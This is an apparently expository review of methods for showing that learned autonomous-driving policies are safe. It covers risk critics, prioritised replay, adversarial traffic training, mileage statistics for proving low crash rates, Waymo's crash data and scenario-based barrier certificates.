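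A useful test would therefore report results for rare states separately. The assessor should select these states by physical criteria, such as a gap under 5 m followed by braking above 4 m/s², because selecting states where the critic's risk estimate is high would leave out those where it underestimates the risk. The states also must not have appeared in the critic's training. The assessor would restart the simulator many times from each state, vary the behaviour of the other drivers, and count how often one fixed version of the policy collides.

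The number of runs needed to check the critic's risk estimate depends on the estimate. If the critic predicts a 20% chance of collision, 400 runs measure the true rate with a standard error of two percentage points. If it predicts one in 10,000, 400 runs will almost certainly contain no collision, and by the 3/ε rule it takes about 30,000 collision-free runs to show that the risk is no higher than predicted. The check also requires the critic's output to be a probability, which it isn't if future collisions are discounted. Discounting gives a certain collision 200 steps away the same output as a 13% chance of an immediate one. A good result would show only that the critic is calibrated against the simulator's drivers, who may not brake the way real ones do.

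### Does predicting harm improve driving?

*Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* studies a predictor trained without bootstrapping. After each simulated drive, the program labels every state with the number of time steps until the next collision or departure from the road. A network learns to predict the probability that this number falls in each of 30 intervals, the last of which covers 58 steps or more and includes drives without any violation. The policy receives these probabilities as extra inputs. Since the labels are observed outcomes, an error in one prediction doesn't feed into the next. However, the memory keeps labeled states from the whole of training, so some labels come from drives by an earlier and probably less skilled version of the policy.

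The researchers added this method, SRPL, to five constrained training algorithms. They trained on 5,000 recorded scenarios from Waymo and, separately, on 5,000 from nuPlan, another collection of real drives. They then tested on 1,000 new scenarios from the same source as the training data. Colliding or leaving the road added 2 to the cost. In the table, success means reaching the destination, and each entry gives the result without SRPL and then with it.

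| Algorithm | Waymo: cost | Waymo: success | nuPlan: cost | nuPlan: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 88% → 82% | 3.26 → 1.33 | 79% → 78% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72% → 66% |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92% | 2.49 → 5.17 | 52% → 71% |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 82% → 83% | 1.56 → 3.52 | 92% → 74% |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89% → 93% | 3.24 → 2.75 | 78% → 85% |

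SRPL lowered the cost for four algorithms on Waymo's scenarios. On nuPlan's, it lowered the cost for three algorithms and more than doubled it for the other two. Only P3O improved on all four measures. The researchers suspect that CPO, which restricts how far the policy can change in one update, becomes too cautious when it also receives warnings.

They also tested each policy on the dataset it had not trained on, which is a closer test of unfamiliar situations. When policies moved from Waymo's busier traffic to nuPlan's, SRPL reduced the cost for four of the five algorithms. In the opposite direction, it raised the cost for three. PPO-Lagrangian was one of the two that improved, from 3.49 to 1.45. But with SRPL its cars completed only 37% of the route on average instead of 73%, which gave them fewer chances to hit anything, and they left the road in 40% of scenarios instead of 24%.

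SRPL helped more consistently against sensor noise. With random errors in the laser scanner's readings, the cost of plain CPO rose from about 2 to over 10, while the cost of CPO with SRPL stayed below 3. All these figures measure how well the cars drove. The study doesn't compare the predicted times with the observed ones, so on nuPlan the predictions may have been wrong, or the policies may have used correct ones poorly.

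### Replaying the surprising moments

Li and Okhrin address rare dangers more directly with prioritised replay, which draws some stored experiences from memory more often than others. They measure risk at any moment as the probability of a collision times the harm it would do. Harm ranges from 0 to 1 and rises with the change in speed a road user would undergo, so a cyclist hit by a car scores higher than the driver.

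The program calculates the collision probability from a predicted path for each road user, with a margin of uncertainty around it. If the mean predicted path does not overlap the automated vehicle's planned path, the program sets the probability to zero. Otherwise, the probability is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the two paths in standard deviations of the prediction. The overlap check saves a lot of computation, but it can also exclude rare cases from the risk estimate. For example, if a neighbouring car has a 5% chance of cutting in but its mean predicted path stays in its lane, the calculated risk is zero.

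Li and Okhrin found that the cost was close to zero for nearly all of training, with occasional spikes. Their program therefore replays an experience more often if the critics predicted it badly. The priority is a weighted sum of the errors in predicted reward and predicted cost, and the weight on the cost error varies between one sixth and five sixths. This favours dangerous moments, because spikes in risk are usually surprising, but a very risky moment still gets a low priority if the critics already predict its cost and reward well. The cost error also adds nothing to the priority of a close call if the formula gives it zero cost and the cost critic predicts zero too.

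To see what replay contributed, they trained the system with and without it on 1,300 Waymo scenarios and tested both versions on 75 others. With the cost limit at 0.6, the average risk to other road users was 0.071 with prioritised replay and 0.165 without. The gap narrowed at looser limits, with averages of 0.088 against 0.139 at 0.75 and 0.099 against 0.134 at 1.0. A variant that counts only the risk to the automated vehicle did worse with prioritised replay at one of the three limits. The spread of the results was about as large as the averages, but the direction was fairly consistent.

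These numbers come from the same risk formula that guided the training, so the test also misses any danger that the formula scores as zero because two mean paths don't overlap. Li and Okhrin partly make up for this by also recording the time to collision, which assumes only that everyone keeps the same speed and direction. The full system had just three instances in which this time fell below 2 seconds while the risk to others exceeded 0.25. Because of the second condition, this count still depends partly on the risk formula.

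### What oversampling does to the estimate

Suppose that a dangerous cut-in makes up one in 10,000 scenarios on the road, that the policy crashes in 20% of such cut-ins, and that it never crashes otherwise. The true failure probability is 0.2/10,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁵. A developer now makes the cut-in a hundred times as common, so that it fills 1% of the training data. The average crash rate in those data is 0.2/100, or 2 × 10⁻³, which is a hundred times too high. (If the policy also crashed in ordinary scenarios, the factor would be smaller.)

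Weighting the scenarios can correct this average, as it does in importance sampling for tests. Each dangerous cut-in gets a weight equal to its real share divided by its share in training, which is 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01. Each ordinary scenario gets a weight of 0.9999/0.99, or about 1.01. The weighted crash rate is again 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁵.

But weighting works only on cases in the data. Suppose another kind of cut-in, on a wet road, occurs once in 50,000 scenarios and leads to a crash half the time. It raises the true failure probability from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. If the simulator never produces it, the weighted estimate stays at 2 × 10⁻⁵ however many scenarios the developer runs.

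Prioritised replay has a subtler effect, because how often it replays a visit depends on the outcome. Suppose the memory holds ten visits to the same state, two of which ended in a crash, and the program replays each visit in proportion to its prediction error. If the critic correctly predicts a crash probability of 0.2, the error is 0.8 for a visit with a crash and 0.2 for one without. The two crashes then make up half of all replays and pull the prediction upwards. Without correction, the prediction settles at one third, where it matches the crashes' share of replays. Li and Okhrin apply weights that should remove this bias by the end of training.

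A developer may not mind a critic that overestimates risk, since the policy will probably drive more carefully. The overestimate becomes a problem only when somebody reports the critic's output as a failure probability, or when λ rises so far that the car hardly moves.

### Traffic that works against the policy

Replay can only repeat what the simulator has already produced. Adversarial training goes further and changes the other cars' behaviour to make the policy fail. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes such a system, ADV-0, which starts from recorded Waymo scenarios. A network trained on real traffic proposes several paths for another car. For each path y, the program estimates the total reward J(y) that the current policy would earn, and the ideal adversary would choose y with a probability proportional to

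p(y) exp(−J(y)/τ)

Here p(y) is how likely the path is in ordinary traffic, and τ sets how strongly the choice favours harmful paths. The driving policy then trains in the resulting traffic. ADV-0 also periodically adjusts the path generator towards the paths that most harm the current policy, so the attacks change as the policy improves. Running every candidate in full would take too long, so ADV-0 estimates J from the policy's recent drives. When it compares two candidates, it picks the more harmful one about 80% of the time, so it misses some of the worst attacks.

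The study trained policies with six learning algorithms and tested them in recorded traffic and against four generators: ADV-0 itself, two other adversarial methods called CAT and SAGE, and a simple heuristic. The table gives average crash rates.

| Training traffic | Recorded | ADV-0 | CAT | SAGE | Heuristic | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 20.9% | 37.4% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 31.0% | 32.0% |
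| Heuristic | 20.1% | 33.1% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 27.9% | 28.7% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 27.9% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 28.9% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 21.7% | 24.0% |

This is good evidence that training against dangerous traffic makes policies safer. ADV-0 cut the average crash rate by a quarter compared with training on recorded traffic alone. Crashes fell both against generators not used in its training and in recorded traffic, where training on too many emergencies might have made a policy worse. ADV-0's policies also outperformed CAT's against CAT's own attacks. A plausible explanation is that policies learn little from uneventful driving, as Liu and Feng's argument implies, and ADV-0 replaces much of it with critical moments. The resulting policies still crashed in about one in six recorded scenarios, which is far too often for a road vehicle.

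Xu and colleagues applied adversarial training to false sensor readings instead of hostile traffic, in four control tasks. In their most favorable comparison, they report a cost under attack 191 times lower than that of earlier methods, but such a ratio can get very large when the lower cost is close to zero.

### Why the training generator makes a poor examiner

After such training, a developer may want to cite the policy's low crash rate against the generator as evidence of safety, but that rate depends on the generator as much as on the policy. In the ADV-0 study, the same conventionally trained policy crashed in 16.8% of recorded scenarios, 13.9% of those from the adversarial generator GOOSE, 40.7% with ADV-0 and 69.6% with the heuristic. A developer who tested only with GOOSE would have concluded that adversarial traffic was easier for the policy than recorded traffic.

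If the policy has trained against the generator, the result is harder still to interpret. The policy may have learned to brake early for cut-ins in general, or only for the kinds this generator produces. If the generator can't produce cut-ins on wet roads, both training and testing omit them, and the measured crash rate still falls. The critic has the same gap because it learned from the same traffic. A low predicted risk and a low crash rate are therefore not independent evidence when both come from one generator.

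The ADV-0 paper does offer a theorem that it calls a safety certificate. If the policy keeps its expected cost below η in the adversarial traffic, then its expected cost in real traffic is at most

η + √2 γ C √K / (1 − γ)²

where C is the largest cost in one time step and K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the adversary has moved from the generator's original traffic. The proof treats that original traffic as an accurate copy of the real thing, so it excludes any event the pretrained generator considers impossible. The bound is also extremely loose. With γ at 0.99 and C at 1, the factor in front of √K is about 14,000, while the discounted cost of a drive can't exceed 100 anyway. K would have to be below about 0.00005 for the bound to rule anything out. The paper lists a divergence of 0.27 for one long training run. If that is the same quantity, the bound is over 7,000.

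Better evidence comes from scenarios that neither the policy nor the generator has influenced. ADV-0 tests policies on dangerous moments found in real Waymo recordings and kept out of training, such as those with less than 0.4 seconds to a collision or with unusually hard braking. When the other cars reacted to it, the ADV-0 policy had near misses in 63% of these scenarios, compared with 90% for policies trained only on recorded traffic. The events are real, but the policies drove through them in a simulator. Because the scenarios were chosen for their danger, the 63% can be used to compare policies but not to estimate how often the car would have a near miss on the road.

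## How much driving would it take to prove that serious crashes are rare?

Ordinary driving can be used to measure how often a car would crash in normal use, because real traffic presents each scenario as often as it occurs there (the operational distribution). In their paper on scenario-based testing, Zhao and colleagues treat the miles a car drives as a random sequence of concrete scenarios from that distribution. An assessor who counts crashes per mile therefore doesn't have to estimate how common cut-ins are or model how other drivers brake. But measuring the rate of fatal crashes this way takes an enormous number of miles.

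### From 275 million miles to 11 billion

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to match human drivers. In 2013, American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so the failure probability to rule out is ε = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. The 3/ε rule then gives

n = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death, at 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

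A clean record of this length gives only an upper bound on the death rate, and estimating the rate itself requires observing deaths. After x deaths, the 95% interval is about x ± 1.96√x, a relative error of 1.96/√x. Reducing that error to 20% requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the human rate, that takes 96/ε, or 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would need 400 years to drive.

Proving that a car is slightly better than human drivers takes longer still. If its true death rate were 20% lower, 5 billion miles would give only an even chance of a statistically significant result. For an 80% chance, Kalra and Paddock calculate more than 11 billion. Injuries and ordinary crashes are far more common, so they need much less driving:

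| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the rate is no higher, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement, with 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

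These figures assume that human drivers' rates are fixed and exactly known. But the death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and police records miss many injuries and crashes. Kalra and Paddock point out that allowing for this uncertainty would increase the required mileage further.

### What one death costs

If one person dies during the test, the largest rate ε still compatible with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

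(1 + εn) e^(−εn) = 0.05

which gives εn = 4.74. The requirement rises from about 3/ε to about 4.7/ε, or from 275 million miles to 435 million. With two deaths it is 6.3/ε, or 578 million.

The company has to choose the number of permitted deaths before it starts. Suppose it plans to drive 275 million miles without a death, but one occurs, and it then extends the test to 435 million miles. A car with the same death rate as the average human driver has a 5% chance of passing at the first stage and a further 2.6% chance of passing at the second, so the procedure's confidence level is about 92% instead of 95%.

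If the test allows a few deaths from the outset, a car that is much safer than human drivers is more likely to pass. A car whose true death rate is 80% lower than theirs would have about an 87% chance of having no more than two deaths in 578 million miles. The 11 billion miles are therefore needed only to detect a small improvement, and a large commercial fleet could drive enough to detect a big one within a few years. But the fleet would be carrying passengers throughout, so the proof would come long after the decision to release the car.

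### When miles are not separate tests

The calculations assume that each mile has the same chance of failure and that failures occur independently, but neither assumption is quite true. For example, a car might be ten times as likely to crash on a wet mile as on a dry one. If 10% of the test miles were wet but half the miles in later use are, the crash rate will be 2.9 times the rate in the test, even though the car and its behaviour on any given road haven't changed.

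Independence fails when one unusual condition affects many vehicles at once. On 20 December 2025, about a third of San Francisco lost power (Mission Local, 2025). The outage knocked out traffic signals and mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo could not keep up with these requests, by its own account in Smart Cities Dive. Cars stopped in the street, and Waymo suspended its service across the city.

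The company also said its vehicles had successfully handled 7,000 dark signals, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). If these were 7,000 independent tests without a failure, the 3/ε rule would bound the failure probability at 0.04%. But they all came from one power cut, and the cars relied on the same remote staff. Statisticians correct for such clustering by dividing the number of tests m by 1 + (m − 1)r, where r is the correlation between any two results. Even a correlation of 0.01, a value chosen for illustration, would reduce the 7,000 signals to the equivalent of about 99 independent tests, raising the bound to roughly 3%.

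Reports of the power cut describe blocked traffic rather than crashes, so a crash count would have recorded nothing. The danger is greater in an earthquake or a fire, when, as Axios notes, hundreds of stationary robotaxis could get in the way of emergency vehicles. Adding cars does little to help test for such events. If a city suffers one every ten years on average, a two-year trial there has an 82% chance of missing it, whether the fleet has 300 cars or 3,000. Driving in several cities helps if their disasters are unrelated.

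### Using what is known before the test

The 3/ε rule doesn't use anything engineers know about a car before it goes on the road. Bayesian methods can include that knowledge, but they normally require a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and engineers can rarely justify one. When the data contain few or no failures, an arbitrary choice of prior can also determine the answer.

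Conservative Bayesian inference needs much less prior information. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to road deaths using only two beliefs about the car. The engineers have confidence w that its death rate per mile is at or below a design goal g. They are also certain that the rate is no lower than some tiny floor, because tyres and engines can fail even if the software is perfect. Infinitely many priors are consistent with these beliefs. The method finds the one that gives the lowest probability, after the test, that the death rate is at or below the claimed bound ε.

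For a test without deaths, that worst prior has only two points. It puts the probability w exactly at g, the highest rate the engineers' belief allows. The remaining 1 − w goes just above ε, where the claim is false but clean miles are least able to expose it. (A much more dangerous car would soon have a fatal crash and give itself away.) After n clean miles, the probability that the claim is true is at least

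w(1 − g)ⁿ / [w(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − w)(1 − ε)ⁿ]

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives, very nearly,

n = ln[19(1 − w)/w] / (ε − g)

where 19 is 0.95/0.05. Zhao and colleagues take ε as the human death rate and set g a hundred times lower. If w is 0.9, the logarithm is 0.75 and the car needs 69 million clean miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If w is only 0.1, it needs 476 million. The two methods agree when w is about one half, although only the Bayesian 95% is a probability that this particular car meets the bound.

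### Does the prior do all the work?

A sceptic can object that most of the confidence comes from the engineers' belief rather than from the driving. With w at 0.9, the odds that the car meets its goal are 9 to 1 before it has driven a mile, and the target is 19 to 1. The 69 million miles only have to roughly double the odds. If the engineers raised w to 0.95, the formula would require no driving.

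Zhao and colleagues reply that w needs evidence of its own. It could come from earlier systems that passed similar checks, by counting what fraction later proved free of safety faults. They suggest basing w on simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional means. A complete prior also contains assumptions, but they are harder to see and dispute than a single number. Testing can never support a bound tighter than g, because the engineers made no claim about rates below g.

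After one death, the theorem of Zhao and colleagues raises the requirement for matching human drivers from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, far above the 435 million of the classical calculation. The increase occurs because the worst prior now places the probability w at the floor, which they set at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, instead of at the goal g. A car that safe would almost never have had the accident, so the death is strong evidence against the engineers' belief. Unlike the requirement for a test without deaths, this one depends on the floor, and a floor of 10⁻¹² would reduce it to about 0.9 billion miles.

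The reply is a sound defence of the method, but justifying w can still be difficult in practice. A developer can base the case for w on a simple emergency brake. If a neural network chooses every manoeuvre, however, there is hardly any record of comparable systems from which to calculate w, so a value of 0.9 would be little more than an opinion.

An assessor who tries to be cautious can still overstate how safe a car is. The worst prior depends on the question, and Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst prior for the average death rate to calculate confidence in a bound gives results that are too optimistic. Poor records can have the same effect. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that either allows or overrides the car's planned manoeuvre. The monitor can miss a danger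 or intervene needlessly, but some logs don't record which kind of mistake it made. They find that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to interpret them conservatively.

### Can a new version inherit old miles?

The count of miles without a death restarts with each retrained version, so frequent updates keep it low. If a company updates its software every three months and its fleet drives 50 million miles between updates, a record of no deaths for the latest version alone supports an upper bound no lower than 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. Pooling all versions until they reach 275 million miles gives a tighter bound, but it applies only to their average death rate. If the earlier versions were almost perfect and the latest were four times as deadly as a human driver, there would still be an 11% chance of no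 deaths in the pooled record.

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted growth models, which track improvement over time, to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, the occasions on which a human driver took over. They recommend such models for planning tests but not for safety claims, because a version that needs fewer takeovers on average may have a new and deadlier fault.

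Zhao and colleagues offer a more careful argument in their 2020 paper. The assessor states a degree of confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the method again looks for the least favourable prior. Suppose the old version has completed 69 million clean miles, with w at 0.9, and the target is still 95% confidence in matching human drivers:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
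|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

A doubt of 1% requires 19 million miles. At 80% doubt, the new version needs more driving than the 69 million miles the old one needed from scratch, because the assessor no longer directly claims 90% confidence that the new car meets the design goal. Beyond a certain point, a longer clean record for the old version starts to raise the requirement for the new one again, because the old version looks so safe that its record is increasingly weak evidence about a possibly worse successor.

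One possible justification for 99% is Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that an unchanged conventional safety subsystem might keep the overall failure rate roughly constant while the learned part evolves. They caution that a new learned part also changes which failures the subsystem has to catch. For example, a policy retrained to brake earlier for cut-ins might start stopping abruptly on slip roads, where an emergency brake can't prevent a lorry from hitting the car from behind. The developer would need evidence that the changes are confined to situations the subsystem can handle.

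### Attempts to drive less

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to cut test mileage. Its baseline follows ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise without a component failing. The worked example is an automatic emergency brake that might brake for no reason and cause a rear-end collision. The assessor divides the distance people drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions, adds a safety factor, and requires the car to travel at least that far between false activations of the brake. A statistical model then calculates how many test miles are needed to show that the brake meets this target.

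For each proposed way to reduce test driving, the reviewers asked whether anyone could quantify the reduction, what might invalidate it, which steps were missing, and whether the method worked without access to the system's internals. Every method had substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads. A draft technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, suggests that cars which drive themselves but may hand control back to a person need about as much road testing as current driver-assistance systems. Betschinske and colleagues note that the usual derivation would require an infeasible amount of testing for such cars, so the draft's figure needs some other justification.

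Another option is to release cars before the evidence is complete and limit the harm they can do in the meantime. Kalra's (2017) testimony to the US Congress, *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, proposed exempting a small number of vehicles from existing safety standards first, and more once they had proved safe. A car ten times as deadly as a human driver would cause about one death in its first 9 million miles on average, so a small fleet limits the harm if the cars turn out to be unsafe. Salako and Muhammad describe a formal version by Bishop and others, in which driving without incident at each stage supports a conservative prediction for the next. Releasing cars in stages reduces the risk, but the first passengers still ride in cars with only weak evidence of safety.

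### What 271 million driverless miles can settle

Kalra and Paddock wrote that a fleet of 100 self-driving cars would be larger than any that existed at the time. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers on similar roads. The human figures come from police reports, exclude motorways, and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. For crashes causing injuries of any severity, Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes to the human figures.

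The crash counts in the table below are calculated from Waymo's published differences. The intervals are calculated from those counts using the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses.

| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles (95% interval) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | −82% |
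| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 0.01 (0.002–0.032) | −95% |

Chance can't explain differences this large in injury and airbag crashes. The interval for serious crashes is wide because there were only three, but even its upper end is less than a sixth of the human rate of 0.21. The count may rise, since Waymo doesn't include a crash in this class until it has obtained the police report. A few more cases would change the percentage considerably but wouldn't reverse the result.

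Independent researchers have reached a similar conclusion with less data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) summarizes its study, which found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting crashes of the kind that people typically report to the police. The study covered about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reported 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but a slightly higher rate than human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own injury figures show a larger reduction in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%). The two analyses count different crashes over different years, so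 they needn't agree, but the size of the advantage evidently depends on the outcome and the benchmark.

It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars match human drivers on deaths. Waymo's table combines deaths with serious injuries. At the 2013 national rate, about three people would have died over 271 million miles of human driving. Even with no deaths, a record of that length would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed to show that the cars match that rate. It would also combine several years of software, including the version that Waymo replaced across its fleet after the power cut.

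Averages over all driving are also weak evidence about particular dangers. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes (88 against an expected 169). In many of these rear-end crashes, another driver probably hit a Waymo car, since the IIHS study found that Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did but were rear-ended only 40% less often (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Neither the junction figure nor the rear-end figure isolates close cut-ins on wet roads. The cars also keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so the record can't be extended to motorways elsewhere.

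Waymo's crash rate reflects its complete service, including the sensors, maps, remote staff and the company's decisions about where to operate, as well as the software that chooses each manoeuvre. None of the published figures isolates the effect of a learned policy, let alone one trained under a cost limit. A developer who installed a new constrained policy in the same cars would keep the sensors and maps, but could count the old miles only to the extent that there was evidence the new policy was no worse.

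## What do guarantees computed from sampled trajectories prove?

A simulator can run many more drives than a road fleet. Each run produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from the start of an episode to its end. An assessor can count the failures and bound the failure probability with the Clopper–Pearson method. Some researchers also want to use the trajectories to describe the states from which the policy drives safely. But they fit that description to the same trajectories they use as evidence for it, so it will usually look more accurate on those than on new ones.

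### Replacing every case with N sampled ones

Scenario optimisation fits a solution to a random sample and bounds how often that solution will fail in new cases. Suppose an engineer wants the shortest reserve distance r that covers the gap a car loses in any cut-in. The engineer can't check every possible cut-in, so they draw N at random, calculate the loss in each, and set r to the largest. Each random draw is called a "scenario", and it could be a cut-in or a whole simulated drive. The next cut-in exceeds r only if its loss is the largest of all N + 1. Since all the cut-ins come from the same distribution, the chance of this is at most 1/(N + 1).

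Most problems have several adjustable numbers. Write x for these d numbers, J(x) for the quantity to minimise, and g(x, ω) ≤ 0 for the requirement in a random case ω. The engineer would like to solve

minimise J(x) subject to P(g(x, ω) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε

which is usually too hard. Scenario optimisation replaces the probability with N sampled requirements:

minimise J(x) subject to g(x, ωᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N

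If the problem is convex, at most d of the N cases determine the solution, so deleting the rest would not change it. (A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.) The solution can fail on a new case only if that case would have been one of the d decisive cases in a sample of N + 1, so the average chance of failure is at most d/(N + 1).

That is an average over all possible samples, and the engineer has only one. The control theorists Marco Campi and Simone Garatti proved a bound that holds with a chosen confidence. Xue, Fränzle and colleagues (2019), in *Probably Approximate Safety Verification of Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, restate it in a form that lets the engineer discard k of the sampled cases. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. If

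C(k+d−1, k) · Σᵢ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ, with i running from 0 to k + d − 1

then at confidence 1 − δ, the solution breaks the requirement in a new case with a probability of at most ε. The factor in front allows for the engineer's freedom to choose which cases to discard. With one adjustable number and no discarded cases, the condition becomes (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ, the same as for a clean test.

The theorem requires the N cases to be independent draws from the distribution the claim is about. J must be convex, and each case must permit a convex, closed set of values for x. The sampled problem must always have exactly one solution, its permitted set must have a nonempty interior, and the solution must violate every discarded case. The distribution can have any shape, as long as the engineer can sample traffic from it.

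The theorem requires convexity, so it does not apply to training the driving policy on N sampled scenarios with the policy's weights as x. A neural network has thousands of weights or more, and safety requirements are not convex in them. Researchers therefore keep the policy fixed and apply the theorem to a much simpler function that describes the policy's safe states.

For planning, a simpler formula is convenient. When no cases are discarded and Nε exceeds d − 1, a standard tail inequality shows that the sum is at most exp(−(Nε − d + 1)² / 2Nε). This is no greater than δ if

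N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d)

With d = 10 and δ = 0.001, the bracket is 16.9. A bound of ε = 0.1 then requires about 340 runs, and a bound of one in a million requires about 34 million. The exact condition requires only 220 and about 23 million, while a clean test with nothing fitted requires about 70 and 7 million. Fitting ten numbers to the sample therefore takes roughly three times as many runs as the clean test. This increase is modest, but the number of runs depends mostly on ε, and the theorem does not reduce that dependence.

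### Barrier certificates

The function that researchers usually fit is a barrier certificate, B, which assigns a number to each state. Singh and Easwaran (2024), in *PAS*, define it by two conditions:

- B(s) ≥ 0 for every initial state s.
- If B(s) ≥ 0, then B(s′) ≥ 0 for every state s′ that can come next.

A trajectory that starts in the region where B ≥ 0 can then never leave it. If B is negative in every dangerous state, the policy is safe.

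Take a car with gap g to the car ahead and closing speed v. The car ahead keeps a constant speed, and the policy brakes at 6 m/s² until the speeds match. A suitable certificate is

B = g − v²/12

With a gap of 7.6 m and a closing speed of 3 m/s, B is 6.85. A tenth of a second later, the gap is 7.33 m, the closing speed is 2.4 m/s, and B is still 6.85. Braking reduces the gap g and v²/12 by equal amounts, so B stays constant. If B starts at zero or above, the gap therefore never falls below zero. This proves safety for all such starting points without any simulated runs, but only because the example assumes exactly how the car brakes.

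The probabilistic versions allow a small chance of error, and they differ in what they sample. Xue and colleagues still use a model of the motion and sample only the starting states. Their certificate is an exact proof for the starting states it covers, and the scenario theorem bounds the share it leaves out. They draw starting states uniformly, arguing that each one matters equally in a safety-critical system. ε therefore limits how much of the range of possible starting states is left out, which may be very different from the share of real drives that begin in those states.

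*A Barrier-Based Scenario Approach to Verify Safety-Critical Systems* (2022) samples the system's motion. The engineer proposes a function h before drawing any data, and a linear program then finds the largest γ for which h(next state) ≥ γ·h(current state) in every sampled step. If γ is at least zero, h is a valid barrier with high probability. If γ is negative, a sampled step broke the safety condition. Fitting a single number takes few samples, but finding a good h is hard when the policy is a neural network.

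### A certificate from trajectories alone

Singh and Easwaran's method needs only a simulator that returns a cost at every time step, not a model of the motion or a list of unsafe states. They run the policy N times, add up the discounted cost of each trajectory, and count it as a violation if the total exceeds a threshold α. They set aside the k violating trajectories and start with a linear function, B(s) = w·s + b, that is non-negative at all initial states. For each state inside the region in the remaining trajectories, the program finds the next state with the lowest B and adjusts w and b to raise B there. After many repetitions, it returns the region and a bound ε that depends on N and k.

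A linear B can describe only a region with a flat boundary. The true boundary in the braking example, g = v²/12, is curved, so a straight line would leave out some safe states or include some dangerous ones.

A more serious problem is that Singh and Easwaran's optimisation may not be convex, and Campi and Garatti's theorem does not cover non-convex problems without a further argument. The optimisation applies the cost limit only to the part of a trajectory inside the region. Suppose that two states in one trajectory each carry 60% of the permitted cost, so the region can contain either state but not both. A boundary halfway between one that admits only the first state and one that admits only the second may admit both, which would make the permitted set non-convex. However, Singh and Easwaran treat the number of violating trajectories as fixed for a given sample and threshold. If the assessor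 counts violations over whole trajectories, a Clopper–Pearson bound based on that number is valid whether or not the problem is convex.

### Training on the states between two boundaries

Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, extend this method so that the certificate also guides training. They first train a policy with PPO for 100,000 episodes, using images of the simulated scene as input. Alongside it they train a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The first compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and the second reconstructs the image from that list. Similar scenes should get similar lists. The second network can also turn new lists into images, so the autoencoder can generate states that the policy has not encountered.

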